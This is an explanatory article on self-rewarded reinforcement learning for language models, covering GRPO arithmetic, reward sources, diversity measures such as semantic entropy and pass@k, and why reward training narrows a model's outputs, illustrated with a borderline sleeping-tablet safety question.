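# Self-rewarded training, diversity of reasoning and hard safety judgments

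## Background: training a model on rewards, including its own

Self-rewarded training is a form of reinforcement learning in which a language model supplies the reward for its own outputs. In reinforcement learning, a system's outputs are scored, and an algorithm makes the higher-scoring behaviour more likely. For language models, the score has usually come from outside the model, such as from a person who prefers one response to another, a reference answer, or a program that runs the model's code. Outside scores cost money and are unavailable for many questions. Researchers have therefore tried rewards that need no outside labels, such as how often the model's answers agree with one another.

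A model that learns from its own outputs may come to produce fewer kinds of them. This may do little harm on an arithmetic problem with one right answer, but it could do more on a safety question where the right response depends on who is asking and why. It is not yet clear whether it does, and most of the evidence on this loss of variety comes from mathematics.

### How a model writes an answer

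A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. A program then draws one token according to those probabilities and adds it to the text, and the model repeats the step with the longer text. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) treats this as a series of decisions, where the situation is the prompt plus the tokens so far and the action is adding the next token.

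Because each token is drawn at random, the same prompt can get different answers. If one attempt has "Suppose" early on where another has "First", all the later probabilities shift, and the two attempts can end with different methods and different conclusions. The temperature setting controls how random the draw is. At a low temperature the most likely token is nearly always chosen, and at a higher one less likely tokens are chosen more often. The *policy* is the model seen as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. A *rollout* is one complete response sampled from it.

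Many models now write out their reasoning, called a reasoning trace, before they answer. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) used a plain template with instructions to put the reasoning between one pair of tags and the answer between another. During training, the traces grew to hundreds and then thousands of tokens. The reward depended only on the final answer and the format, so two rollouts that matched on both received the same reward even if their reasoning was very different. A model's reasoning could therefore become less varied while its answers stayed as varied as before.

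### One GRPO update

Much of the research on this subject uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO). *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced it as a form of proximal policy optimization (PPO) that needs fewer computing resources. PPO trains a second network, typically about as large as the model, to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO drops this network, samples a group of rollouts for the same prompt, and uses their average reward as the expected reward. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 rollouts per question and *DeepSeek-R1* used 16.

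The distance of a rollout's reward from that average is its *advantage*:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

If six people each shake hands once with everyone else, there are 15 handshakes. A common mistake is to count each handshake twice and get 30. Suppose a model produces four rollouts for this problem, three ending in 30 and one in 15, and each gets a reward of 1 if its answer matches the answer key and 0 if it doesn't. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The correct rollout gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.43, or +1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.58. The update then raises the probability of the tokens in the correct rollout and lowers the probability of those in the other three. In the basic version, every token in a rollout has the same advantage, so the update reinforces a muddled step in a correct rollout as much as the step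 that solved the problem.

If all four rollouts had earned the same reward, every advantage would have been zero and the group would have contributed nothing to training. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025), a recipe that starts with training on mathematics, therefore keeps only groups with at least one correct and one incorrect rollout.

Two devices limit how far an update can go. The first, *clipping*, uses the ratio of a token's probability under the new policy to its probability under the policy that produced the rollout. The algorithm multiplies the advantage once by this ratio and once by a copy of the ratio held between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, then maximizes the smaller product. If ε is 0.2 and a token in the correct rollout had a probability of 0.10, raising it to 0.12 improves the objective, but raising it further brings no more improvement. For a token in a wrong rollout that had a probability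 of 0.50, the improvement stops once the probability has fallen to 0.40. Settings of ε vary widely. *DeepSeek-R1* set it to 10 in its first reinforcement learning stage, which lets a probability grow elevenfold before the limit applies and removes the lower limit. The paper explains that tight clipping discards the learning signal from many tokens, while loose clipping risks instability.

The other device is the *KL penalty*, which discourages the policy from moving away from a reference policy, usually an earlier copy of the same model. GRPO estimates it as r − log r − 1, where r is the reference policy's probability divided by the current one. The estimate is zero when the two match. If the current probability is twice the reference probability, r is 0.5 and the estimate is 0.19. The algorithm multiplies this by a coefficient, which is 0.04 in *DeepSeekMath* and 0.001 in *DeepSeek-R1*.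 With the smaller coefficient, the penalty is about 0.0002, which is very small compared with an advantage of 1.73. DeepSeek also replaced the reference with the latest policy every 400 steps, so the penalty slowed the policy's changes without keeping it close to its starting point.

Practitioners disagree about how the penalty affects variety. Pan and colleagues say it helps the model explore, while *Reasoning Curriculum* drops it to promote exploration.

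### Where the reward comes from

The GRPO arithmetic is the same regardless of who or what sets the reward. In externally rewarded training, the reward comes from reference answers, human preferences, or a separate checker or judge. Training that checks responses with a program or against a reference answer is usually called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). *DeepSeek-R1* combined several external sources. Rules checked mathematical answers, and a compiler ran code against test cases. For safety, DeepSeek trained a separate reward model on 106,000 prompts with responses labeled "safe" or "unsafe".

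Self-rewards come in three kinds:

- **Agreement among rollouts:** the training program treats the most common final answer in the group as if it were correct and pays 1 for matching it and 0 otherwise, as Zuo, Zhang and colleagues did in *TTRL* (2025).
- **Confidence:** a rollout earns more the further the model's next-token probabilities lie, on average, from an even spread over the vocabulary, a measure that Zhao, Kang and colleagues used in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025) under the name self-certainty.
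- **Self-grading:** the model reads its own responses and scores them, as Yuan, Pang and colleagues had Llama 2 70B do in *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024).

The handshake problem shows how much the choice can matter. Here are the same four rollouts under the answer key and under agreement.

| Rollout | Final answer | Reward from key | Advantage | Reward from majority | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
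| A | 30 | 0 | −0.58 | 1 | +0.58 |
| B | 30 | 0 | −0.58 | 1 | +0.58 |
| C | 15 | 1 | +1.73 | 0 | −1.73 |
| D | 30 | 0 | −0.58 | 1 | +0.58 |

Every sign flips, and the only correct rollout gets the strongest downward push. A confidence reward would ignore the final answers and could favor either the mistaken rollouts or the correct one, depending on which had more peaked probabilities.

*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways a majority can be wrong. The model may usually answer 15, and these four rollouts are an unlucky sample. Or 30 may be the answer it gives most often. More rollouts fix the first problem but not the second, which in general nobody can detect without outside supervision.

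Still, majorities are right often enough to be useful. An early DeepSeek model trained with rule-based rewards alone scored 77.9% on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition with one attempt per question and 86.7% when the most common of several answers was scored. Zuo and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model on the AIME questions without the answers, and its score rose from 12.9% to 40.2%. The same method lowered the model's score on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, from 29.1% to 27.7%. Zhao and colleagues used confidence as the reward and raised a 3-billion-parameter model's score on a standard mathematics test from 54.4% to 61.2%. The same model trained with reference answers scored 63.6%.

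Self-grading is harder to do without outside help. Ye, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Rewarding Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning for Open-Ended Reasoning*, trained Qwen3-32B on medical conversations from HealthBench, an OpenAI benchmark with a list of scoring criteria for each conversation. The current version of the model wrote four answers per prompt and graded each against the list, which averaged about 11 criteria. On the benchmark's hard questions, graded by GPT-4.1, the score rose from 0.147 to 0.500, compared with 0.446 when a frozen copy of Qwen3-32B did the grading during training. But the criteria came from the benchmark, whose data physicians had annotated, so the model was applying a standard it had not set. It also graded leniently, giving its own answers 0.288 before training, about twice what GPT-4.1 gave them.

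*Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* (2026) has a 4-billion-parameter policy write the criteria as well. The average task success rate was 74.8%, against 73.1% when the much larger model Kimi wrote the criteria and did the scoring. That advantage appeared only after training on verified successes and failures had improved the policy's criteria. Without that training, the success rate was 72.3%. Both results are for partly external rewards, so they are weaker evidence about a model that relies entirely on its own judgment.

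In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) divide rewards that need no labels into "intrinsic" ones, based on agreement or confidence, and "external" ones. They count a model's verification of its own answers as external, because checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. They don't analyze general self-grading of the kind that Yuan and colleagues studied, so their findings about intrinsic rewards can't be applied to it without further evidence.

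### One request, three kinds of safety case

Safety judgments often lack the answer keys that mathematics has, though some come closer to having one than others. For example, a user might ask a model, "How many of these sleeping tablets would be too many at once?"

Suppose the user has already said that they plan to put the tablets in a flatmate's drink. This is a *clear* case. The model should refuse, and hardly any informed person would disagree.

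If the same question comes without context, the user may be a careful patient, a parent who has found an open packet, or someone thinking of suicide. This is a *borderline* case, meaning that the right handling depends on context the model lacks or on weighing one consideration against another. A good response might give the limit on the label, say what to do after an overdose and ask what prompted the question. A flat refusal would fail the patient and the parent. Refusing a request that deserved an answer is called *over-refusal*.

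In the last version, the user says they already take more than the prescribed dose, will not stop, and want to make it less dangerous. This case is *contested*. Some informed people would give specific limits because the user would otherwise probably guess. Others would say that dosing advice for misuse makes misuse easier. More facts about the user might not settle the disagreement, which is about what a model ought to do.

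The reward methods suit some of these cases better than others. A safety reward model trained on "safe" and "unsafe" labels can handle the flatmate case, but in the contested version, choosing either label means taking a side. Rewarding agreement requires a way to tell which answers match, and He and colleagues point out that many general tasks offer no suitable rule for comparing answers. Someone would first have to sort the responses about the tablets into types such as "refuses", "answers" and "asks a question back", and the result of the vote could depend on how they defined those types. Self-grading needs no such sorting, but it leaves the hard judgment to the model being trained.

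### The question in three links

The claim that self-rewarding damages hard safety judgments is a chain, and each link needs its own evidence:

1. Does reward training narrow a model's outputs?
2. Does self-rewarding narrow them more than external rewards do?
3. Does the narrowing worsen judgment on borderline and contested safety cases?

The accuracy gains reported above don't settle any of these, because single-answer accuracy can rise whether or not the range of answers shrinks. Testing the first link requires measuring that range before and after training, for example with entropy (how uncertain the model is about what comes next) and pass@k (the chance that at least one of k rollouts is correct). Testing the second requires runs that differ only in the reward, as the two halves of the handshake table do. He et al. compared majority votes with true answers in this way, in mathematics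 and with a 1.7-billion-parameter model.

The third link is the hardest to test and does not follow from the other two. A model that has narrowed to refusing the flatmate version of the tablet request is behaving as it should. Training causes harm only if it removes responses or lines of reasoning that a borderline or contested version called for. Most of the safety evidence also comes from models trained with external rewards or on supervised examples. A "no" at the second link would not rule out harm from self-rewarded training, because it could narrow a model no more than external rewards do and still narrow it enough to cause harm.

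## How the range of a model's reasoning is measured

Researchers use "diversity" to mean three things, and training can reduce one without affecting the others. The first is variation between rollouts. If eight users send the bare question about sleeping tablets, the model might refuse some of them, give others the limit on the label and ask the rest why they want to know. The second is variety within a single response, where the reasoning might weigh the risk of suicide, the needs of a worried parent and the strength of the tablets before reaching a verdict. The third is how much the reasoning changes with the prompt, for example when the user mentions a flatmate's drink.

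Most measures capture differences between rollouts, which GRPO also learns from. But each user sees only one rollout, so on a hard safety request the number of considerations in that rollout may matter more.

### Token entropy

Token entropy is the model's average uncertainty about the next token. At each position in a response it is

H = −Σ p(v) ln p(v)

where p(v) is the probability of token v and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Two equally likely tokens give 0.69, and a 90–10 split gives 0.33. Researchers average this over all positions. It costs almost nothing, because the model computes the probabilities anyway.

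Entropy is a good guide to variety in wording. In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model with GRPO under four settings that pushed entropy up or down. Entropy rose and fell with the proportion of distinct word sequences in the responses, with an average rank correlation of 0.88 (1 would mean identical ordering). It was a poor guide to quality, because higher entropy went with lower average scores on a coding benchmark (−0.89) but higher ones on a test of following instructions (0.63).

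Averaging also hides the choices that matter most. Whether a response to the tablet question opens with "Sorry" or "The" may determine whether the model refuses. If the two are equally likely, that position has an entropy of 0.69, but in a 1,000-token response it raises the average by less than 0.001, the same amount as an equally likely choice between "big" and "large".

### Self-BLEU and embedding distance

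Other measures compare the finished texts. BLEU is a score from machine translation for how many short word sequences a text shares with a set of reference texts. Self-BLEU takes each of N responses in turn and uses all the others as the references:

self-BLEU = (1/N) Σ BLEU(response i, all other responses)

A high value means that the responses are alike, so researchers often report 1 minus self-BLEU as the diversity score.

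For embedding distance, a separate model turns each response into a vector, a list of numbers that should be similar for texts with similar content. The distance between responses with vectors a and b is

1 − (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

which is 0 when the vectors point the same way. Averaging over all pairs gives a score for the group.

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?*, checked whether such scores reflect different ways of solving a mathematics problem. Seventeen annotators judged whether the solutions in each of 80 pairs used the same approach. All the solutions were correct, and two annotators judged each pair. The researchers compared these judgments with embedding distance and with bigram distance, which is the proportion of a pair's two-word sequences that occur in only one of the two solutions. Both distances were sometimes high for solutions with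 the same approach and low for solutions with different ones.

Lee and colleagues traced the errors to two causes. Correct solutions to one problem repeat much of the same setup (the median word overlap was 61.2%), which obscures differences in approach. Rewording, even as slight as writing *y = mx + b* as *mx − y + b = 0*, was enough to make solutions with the same approach score as more different than solutions with different ones. In a larger test that included self-BLEU, the scores usually distinguished one approach from two, but were much worse at distinguishing two from three.

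### Semantic entropy, with eight responses

Semantic entropy is uncertainty over the meanings of whole responses. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, sampled ten answers to each question, grouped the answers that meant the same and took the entropy of the groups:

semantic entropy = −Σ P(c) ln P(c)

P(c) is the total probability of the answers in group c. A simpler version, which performed about as well, uses the share of answers in the group instead. GPT-3.5 judged whether two answers implied each other, and those that did were put in the same group.

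Take two invented sets of eight responses to the bare tablet question. All sixteen decline to give a number. In one set the wording varies but the reason is always that an overdose can be fatal. In the other the wording is plain and repetitive, but four responses give that reason, two say that tablets differ in strength and two say that the user may be in danger. The simpler version of the formula gives the second set

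−(½ ln ½ + ¼ ln ¼ + ¼ ln ¼) = 1.04

which is close to the maximum for three groups, ln 3 or 1.10.

| | Varied wording, one reason | Plain wording, three reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Sample response | "I can't give a number because overdoses can kill." | "I can't give a number because overdoses can kill." |
| Another from the same set | "Sorry, no figure from me: too many tablets could be fatal." | "I can't give a number because tablet strengths vary." |
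| Bigram distance between the two | 1.00 | 0.55 |
| Semantic entropy, grouped by verdict and reason | 0 | 1.04 |
| Semantic entropy, grouped by verdict alone | 0 | 0 |

Bigram distance ranks the two sets in the wrong order. Semantic entropy ranks them correctly, but only if the grouping takes account of the responses' reasons. Sorting the responses into "refuses" and "answers" gives both sets an entropy of zero.

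The result depends heavily on how responses are grouped. In *The Alignment Tax*, Liu (2026) sampled ten answers to each of 790 factual questions from a model trained on human preferences. All ten answers fell into one group for 40% of the questions when groups were based on shared word pairs, and for 79% when they were based on embeddings. Semantic entropies from different studies are therefore hard to compare unless the studies group responses the same way. Groups can also be too fine, as when Farquhar and colleagues' method separated answers that gave a full date from answers that gave only the year.

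Long texts are also harder to measure. Farquhar and colleagues worked mainly with single sentences, and had to break biographies into separate factual claims. Two reasoning traces of several hundred words will almost never imply each other in full, so nearly every trace would form its own group and the entropy would be near its maximum. Someone therefore has to extract the verdict and the reasons from each trace before grouping them.

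A model can have zero semantic entropy and still be wrong. On questions where all ten answers fell into one group, Liu found that semantic entropy did no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. Token entropy did slightly better, with a wrong answer having a higher value than a right one about 60% of the time. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026) reports that coding models also gave consistent solutions that failed on a large fraction of tasks.

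Small samples make a model's reasoning look narrower than it is. The coding paper notes that researchers have sampled fewer responses as models have become more expensive, from 25 in one study to 10 and then 5 in others. If a model gives a certain reason in 5% of its responses, a sample of 25 will miss it 28% of the time and a sample of 5 will miss it 77% of the time.

### Pass@k and the number of approaches

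To estimate pass@k, researchers usually sample n responses, with n larger than k, count the c correct ones and work out how often a random choice of k from the n would include at least one of them:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k responses from n, and C(n − c, k) is the number of those choices with only wrong responses. Suppose a model answers the handshake problem eight times and gets it right twice. There are 70 ways to choose four of the eight responses and 15 ways to choose four wrong ones, so pass@4 is 1 − 15/70, or 0.79. Pass@1 is 0.25. Calculating pass@4 directly from pass@1, as 1 − (1 − 0.25)⁴, would give 0.68, but this method gives estimates that are too low on average.

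Many researchers treat pass@k at a large k as a sign of how many problems a model can still solve. It requires an answer key, and it doesn't measure how the model reached the answer, so a model with one reliable method can score as high as a model with five.

Lee and colleagues showed that pass@k can rise while the number of different approaches a model uses falls. They had GPT-5.2 group correct solutions by approach, after checking that its judgments matched human labels. It agreed with those labels on 85% of pairs, while the annotators agreed with each other on 80%. They then trained a 3-billion-parameter model on mathematics with GRPO. Pass@32 on olympiad problems rose from 60.3% to 64.4%. On separate problems that can be solved in several ways, the average number of approaches in 16 correct solutions fell from 2.30 to 1.79. A 7-billion-parameter model changed in the same directions. This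 is evidence for the first link, that reward training narrows a model's outputs, but it comes from external rewards and from mathematics.

Other researchers use model judges differently. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) used GPT-4o to group reasoning paths by comparing them, then applied the entropy formula to the groups. *Breaking Winner-Takes-All* (2026) had GPT-5.4 read 32 solutions at once and score from 0 to 10 how much they differed in logic, formulas and framing. Groups are easier to check than scores, because a person can judge whether two solutions belong together, while a score of 6 doesn't show which solutions the judge thought were different. Even so, Lee and colleagues' annotators agreed on only 67% of the pairs in geometry and in counting and probability. People may well find it even harder to agree on whether two safety arguments are the same.

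### Template collapse

The measures so far look at one prompt at a time. A model could score well on them and still give the same few lines of reasoning whatever the prompt was. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, call this *template collapse* and describe it with a standard identity from information theory:

H(Z) = H(Z | X) + I(X; Z)

Z is the reasoning, and X is the prompt plus anything else the model has read by that point. H(Z) is the total variety of reasoning across all prompts, and H(Z | X) is the variety of reasoning for a given prompt. The mutual information, I(X; Z), measures how much the reasoning reveals about which prompt it came from.

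Suppose a model gets the bare tablet question half the time and the flatmate version the other half. On the bare question, it reasons equally often about the label's limit or about suicide. On the flatmate version, it reasons equally often about poisoning or about warning the flatmate. The total entropy of its reasoning is ln 4, or 1.39, made up of 0.69 within each prompt and 0.69 of mutual information between prompt and reasoning. A second model writes only "Safety comes first" or "This is a sensitive topic", equally often for both versions, and adds nothing specific to either. Its entropy within each prompt is also 0.69, but its mutual information is zero. Monitoring only the entropy within prompts would not distinguish the two models.

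The opposite pattern, which the paper calls compressed reasoning, combines little variety within a prompt with high mutual information. A developer may want this pattern when a safety case is clear.

Wang, Gui and colleagues estimated mutual information from the training batch because it can't be computed exactly for long texts. For each reasoning trace, they calculated how likely the model would be to write it after each prompt in the batch, then checked whether it was most likely after the true prompt. The share of traces that pass this test is the *retrieval accuracy*. If the reasoning doesn't depend on the prompt, retrieval accuracy falls to chance, which is 12.5% for a batch of 8 prompts. They also used a continuous score based on how much more likely the trace was after the true prompt than across the batch as a whole.

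Most of the experiments trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model as an agent, which acts in steps and receives rewards from its environment. The tasks included Sokoban (a box-pushing puzzle), web shopping, mathematics and coding. In standard training, retrieval accuracy fell before the success rate did, while entropy within prompts stayed high. Across runs with different training settings, the best estimate of mutual information had a rank correlation of 0.39 with success, compared with −0.11 to −0.14 for entropy.

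According to the paper, when rollouts for the same prompt earn similar rewards, those rewards give little information about which reasoning worked. The KL penalty and any bonus for high entropy still change the model, and in the same way for every prompt. To test this explanation, the researchers sorted prompts by how much their rewards varied and trained separate models on each quarter. On Sokoban, training on the quarter with the most variation gave a success rate of 21.1% and a mutual-information score of 0.95, compared with 11.0% and 0.73 for the quarter with the least. Entropy was similar in both, at 2.02 and 1.87.

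Dropping the prompts with little variation in reward raised average success across four tasks from 67.6% to 74.5% under PPO. But under GRPO, it lowered success by 3 points on FrozenLake, a game about crossing a slippery grid.

One comparison in the paper is evidence against mutual information as a measure of good reasoning. When the researchers kept every prompt but only the eight best and eight worst rollouts for each, success on Sokoban rose from 12.9% to 16.8%, while the mutual-information score fell from 0.83 to 0.20. A low score is therefore a reason to read the traces, but it doesn't by itself show that the reasoning has become worse.

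These results also support the first link for agents trained with external rewards. *RAGEN-2* did not test self-rewards or safety prompts. A model that answered every sensitive request with the same few cautious phrases would fit the paper's definition of template collapse, but this does not show that training produces such a model.

### Measuring safety cases without an answer key

Pass@k is of little use for contested cases, which have no agreed answer key. Token entropy needs no answer key, but in safety it varies with the verdict. *Safety Instincts* (2025) reports that refusals have low token entropy from the start, while responses that comply with harmful requests have higher and more variable entropy. A model that began to refuse more often would probably have lower token entropy even if the reasoning in its refusals hadn't changed. Self-BLEU can show whether refusals have turned into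 a stock phrase, but it reveals little about the reasons behind them.

Semantic entropy is more suitable. *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* (2026) uses it on responses to attack prompts, which are written to make a model behave harmfully. The researchers computed it separately for each prompt and grouped responses by their embeddings, so their figures may have the weaknesses that Lee and colleagues found in embedding distance. For borderline and contested cases, it makes sense to compute semantic entropy twice, once over verdicts and once over reasons. The plainly worded tablet responses would score 0 on verdicts and 1.04 on reasons. In contested cases, researchers can also compare the spread of the model's verdicts with the spread of people's opinions.

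Semantic entropy doesn't capture how much a single response takes into account. For that, experts can list the considerations that a good response should address, much as physicians did for HealthBench, and a judge can check each trace against the list:

coverage = listed considerations that the trace addresses / all listed considerations

The moral-reasoning benchmark MoReBench scores traces against expert criteria of this kind. Suppose the list for the tablet question has six items, including the three reasons above. Each plainly worded response covers one of the six, or 17%, and the eight together cover half. Now suppose another model gives all three reasons in every response. Its semantic entropy is zero, but each user gets a response that covers half the list. This model would look narrower if judged by semantic entropy alone, though most people would prefer its answers.

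Coverage doesn't include good points that the experts left out, and it can count a consideration that has no effect on the model's verdict. Longer traces also tend to mention more considerations, so a fair comparison has to account for length.

Retrieval accuracy could show whether a model's reasoning responds to context. A researcher could test how often the model's own probabilities match each reasoning trace to the version of the tablet request that produced it. With three versions, random guessing would be right one time in three. Traces that only repeat the user's words would be easy to match, so the test would work better with the restated facts removed.

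All of these measures depend on what the model writes, which may not show all of its reasoning. A model may reach a verdict without writing down what led to it, or list several reasons that had no influence. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* partly addresses this by also reporting diversity for only the responses whose reasoning a judge rated as faithful. But a judge that reads the trace can't detect an influence that doesn't show in the text. A researcher can get some independent evidence by changing one fact in the request, such as who will take the tablets, and checking whether the verdict changes.

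## How reward training concentrates a model's answers

Before GRPO existed, researchers had noticed that reward training reduces variety. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a survey of training on human preferences, describes low-entropy outputs as characteristic of the resulting models and cites Kirk and colleagues, who studied the effect on diversity in 2023. Training on checkable answers often reduces variety too. Differences in reward can cause this, but so can the small number of rollouts per prompt, the way the update works and even numerical rounding.

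Most of the evidence comes from mathematics, coding and tool use with external rewards, so it addresses the first link, whether reward training narrows a model's outputs, but not safety judgment.

### The best policy under a KL penalty

For any policy q, the objective of training with a KL penalty is

J(q) = average reward under q − β KL(q ‖ π_ref)

where π_ref is the reference policy, β is the penalty coefficient, and KL(q ‖ π_ref) is the average of ln(q(y) / π_ref(y)) over responses y drawn from q. Exactly one policy maximizes J, and Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, gives a short proof. It starts from a policy that reweights the reference by reward:

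p(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y) / β) / Z

Here r(y) is the reward for response y, and dividing by Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Rearranging gives r(y) = β ln(p(y) / π_ref(y)) + β ln Z. Substituting this into the objective cancels π_ref and leaves

J(q) = β ln Z − β KL(q ‖ p)

Z doesn't depend on q. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions match, so J is highest when q equals p.

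Suppose a model gets the bare question about sleeping tablets. Half the time it gives the label's limit, 30% of the time it asks why the user wants to know, and 20% of the time it refuses. A reward model scores these responses 1.00, 0.95 and 0.90. With β at 0.02, the exponential factors are e^50, e^47.5 and e^45, or 1, 0.082 and 0.0067 after dividing by the largest. Multiplying these by the reference probabilities gives 0.5, 0.0246 and 0.0013. Dividing each product by their total, 0.526, gives the best policy.

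| Response | Reference probability | Reward | Best policy, β = 0.02 | Best policy, β = 0.2 | Best policy, equal rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the label's limit | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.951 | 0.585 | 0.5 |
| Asks why | 0.3 | 0.95 | 0.047 | 0.273 | 0.3 |
| Refuses | 0.2 | 0.90 | 0.003 | 0.142 | 0.2 |

The model now gives the label's limit 95% of the time, although the reward model scored the response that asks why only 0.05 lower. The entropy over the three responses falls from 1.03 to 0.21. In general, training multiplies the ratio of two responses' probabilities by exp(reward difference / β), which is about 12 for a difference of 0.05 and a β of 0.02. If the rewards are equal, the factor is 1 for any β, and the responses keep their reference proportions.

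A reward model could easily be off by 0.05, and on a borderline request several responses may deserve nearly the same score. GRPO can also magnify small differences because it divides by the group's standard deviation. In this example the standard deviation is 0.039, so a gap of 0.05 in reward becomes a gap of 1.3 in advantage. The formula for the best policy therefore applies to GRPO only loosely.

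Without any penalty, the best policy would give only the top-scoring response. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that the goal of maximizing average reward creates this pressure to narrow. On this account, the KL penalty only counteracts the pressure, and developers have to tune it carefully.

### When all correct answers earn the same reward

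RLVR usually gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Without a KL penalty, a policy that always writes the same correct solution gets an average reward of 1, as does one that spreads its responses over fifty correct solutions, so infinitely many policies tie for the best score. Dymetman calls this a degeneracy of binary rewards, since they determine which answers are acceptable but not how to divide probability among them.

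With a KL penalty, only one policy is optimal. This policy multiplies the reference probability of every correct response by the same factor, exp(1/β), before normalization, so correct responses keep their reference proportions. As β approaches zero, it approaches what Dymetman calls the *filtered model*, which is the reference policy with wrong answers removed and the remaining probabilities scaled up to sum to 1. If the reference policy gives two correct solutions probabilities of 0.5 and 0.3 and a wrong one 0.2, the filtered model gives the correct ones 0.625 and 0.375.

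In principle, binary rewards with a small KL penalty would remove errors without reducing the variety among correct answers. Real training differs because it learns from a small sample of rollouts. Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2025) prove in *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* that a correct solution is more likely to gain probability if the model already favored it. They call this *selection bias*. In a group of eight rollouts, a solution that the model gives 30% of the time has a 6% chance of being missing, while one that it gives 5% of the time has a 66% chance. A correct solution that doesn't appear earns no reward, and the correct solutions that do appear gain probability at its expense.

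Gai and colleagues also describe a *reinforcement bias*, in which each correct solution's gain is proportional to its starting probability, even when training finds every correct solution. But proportional gains leave the ratios between correct solutions unchanged, so they can't narrow the range of correct answers by themselves, and in this account selection bias causes the narrowing.

Random error can reduce variety even when it favors no particular answer. Suppose a model splits evenly between two correct solutions, which gives an entropy of 0.69. An uneven batch of rollouts moves the split to 60–40, with either solution equally likely to gain. The average split is still even, but entropy falls to 0.67 whichever solution gains, and the next update starts from the uneven split. Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026) prove in *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* that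 expected entropy falls in a simplified process where every response earns the same reward, if entropy is a concave function of the model's parameters along the update. A single update can still raise entropy. The result also holds when every response earns −1, even though this penalizes common responses most often.

The limits of the model also affect how concentrated its answers become. Dymetman built a toy model that writes three tokens from a vocabulary of three, and a response is correct if its first and last tokens match. The model chooses each token based only on the previous one, so it has no record of the first token when it picks the last. It can still be right every time, for example by always writing the same correct sequence or by copying the previous token at each step. With β at 0.2, the trained model put 97% of its probability on the three sequences that repeat a single token.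 With β at 0.1, it put 97% on just one of those three. The filtered model would have given about 49% to the six correct sequences that don't repeat a single token throughout.

A more varied policy was possible within the same limits, but the one that best covered the filtered model's sequences was correct only 39% of the time, compared with 35% before training. Language models can use all the preceding text, so they are much less restricted than this toy model, and Dymetman presents the argument as a qualitative prediction. However, he found that collapse also occurred at small β in a version that could have represented the filtered model exactly. He attributes this to the strong pull towards correct answers early in training.

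### Why token entropy falls

In real training runs, token entropy tends to fall early and fast. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, trained 11 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters on mathematics and coding, without a KL penalty. On average, 73% of the entropy loss and 76% of the accuracy gain came in the first 200 of 2,400 updates. By update 800, those shares had risen to 94% and over 93%.

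Cui and colleagues explain the fall with a formula for the effect of one update:

change in entropy ≈ −η Cov(ln π(a), π(a) A(a))

Here a is an action (a token or a whole response), π(a) is its probability, A(a) is its advantage and η is the learning rate. The covariance is positive when likely actions tend to have high advantages. The update then makes those actions even more likely, which lowers entropy. When a rare action has a high advantage, the update evens out the probabilities, which raises entropy.

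Suppose that on the handshake problem the model answers 30 with probability 0.75 and 15 with probability 0.25, and that each answer counts as one action. When the answer key sets the reward, 15 has an advantage of +1.73 and 30 has an advantage of −0.58. The covariance is −0.18, so a small update raises entropy by about 0.18 times the learning rate. On another problem where the model is right three times out of four, the same calculation gives +0.18, and entropy falls by the same amount.

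External rewards therefore don't have to reduce entropy, but they usually do because models tend to be right more often when they are confident. In a GRPO run with a 7-billion-parameter model, Cui and colleagues found that the covariance stayed positive but shrank over time. Its curve closely resembled the rate at which entropy fell. Prompts that were easy for the model had higher covariance than hard ones.

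The formula assumes small updates and a separately adjustable score for every action, whereas a real network's parameters affect many actions at once. Tests of it have given conflicting results. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) applied a version of it to 44 intervals between saved checkpoints, from 11 runs that hadn't failed. That version predicted the direction of the change in 42 of the intervals and explained 94% of the variation in its size. Jin and colleagues tracked the same relationship during training and found mostly weak correlations. They suspect the optimizer is the cause, because the theory assumes plain gradient descent and practical training uses more complicated methods. Timescale may also matter, because changes over a longer interval are less noisy than changes over a single step.

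Cui and colleagues also fitted a curve relating accuracy R to token entropy H:

R = −a exp(H) + b

The constants a and b depend on the model and its training data. If a is 0.1 and b is 0.6, accuracy is 0.33 at an entropy of 1, 0.44 at an entropy of 0.5, and 0.50 at an entropy of zero, where it reaches its limit of b − a. As entropy falls, each further drop of the same size raises accuracy by less.

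By fitting the formula to the first 36 updates of runs with the Qwen2.5 models, the researchers predicted accuracy over the next 200 updates with an average error of 0.9 percentage points in mathematics and 1.2 in coding. Results from three different training algorithms followed the same curve. *A Theoretical Lens for RL-Tuned Language Models via Energy-Based Models* (2025) derives an approximate version of the formula, but only for a particular learning-rate schedule and a final model that earns the full reward.

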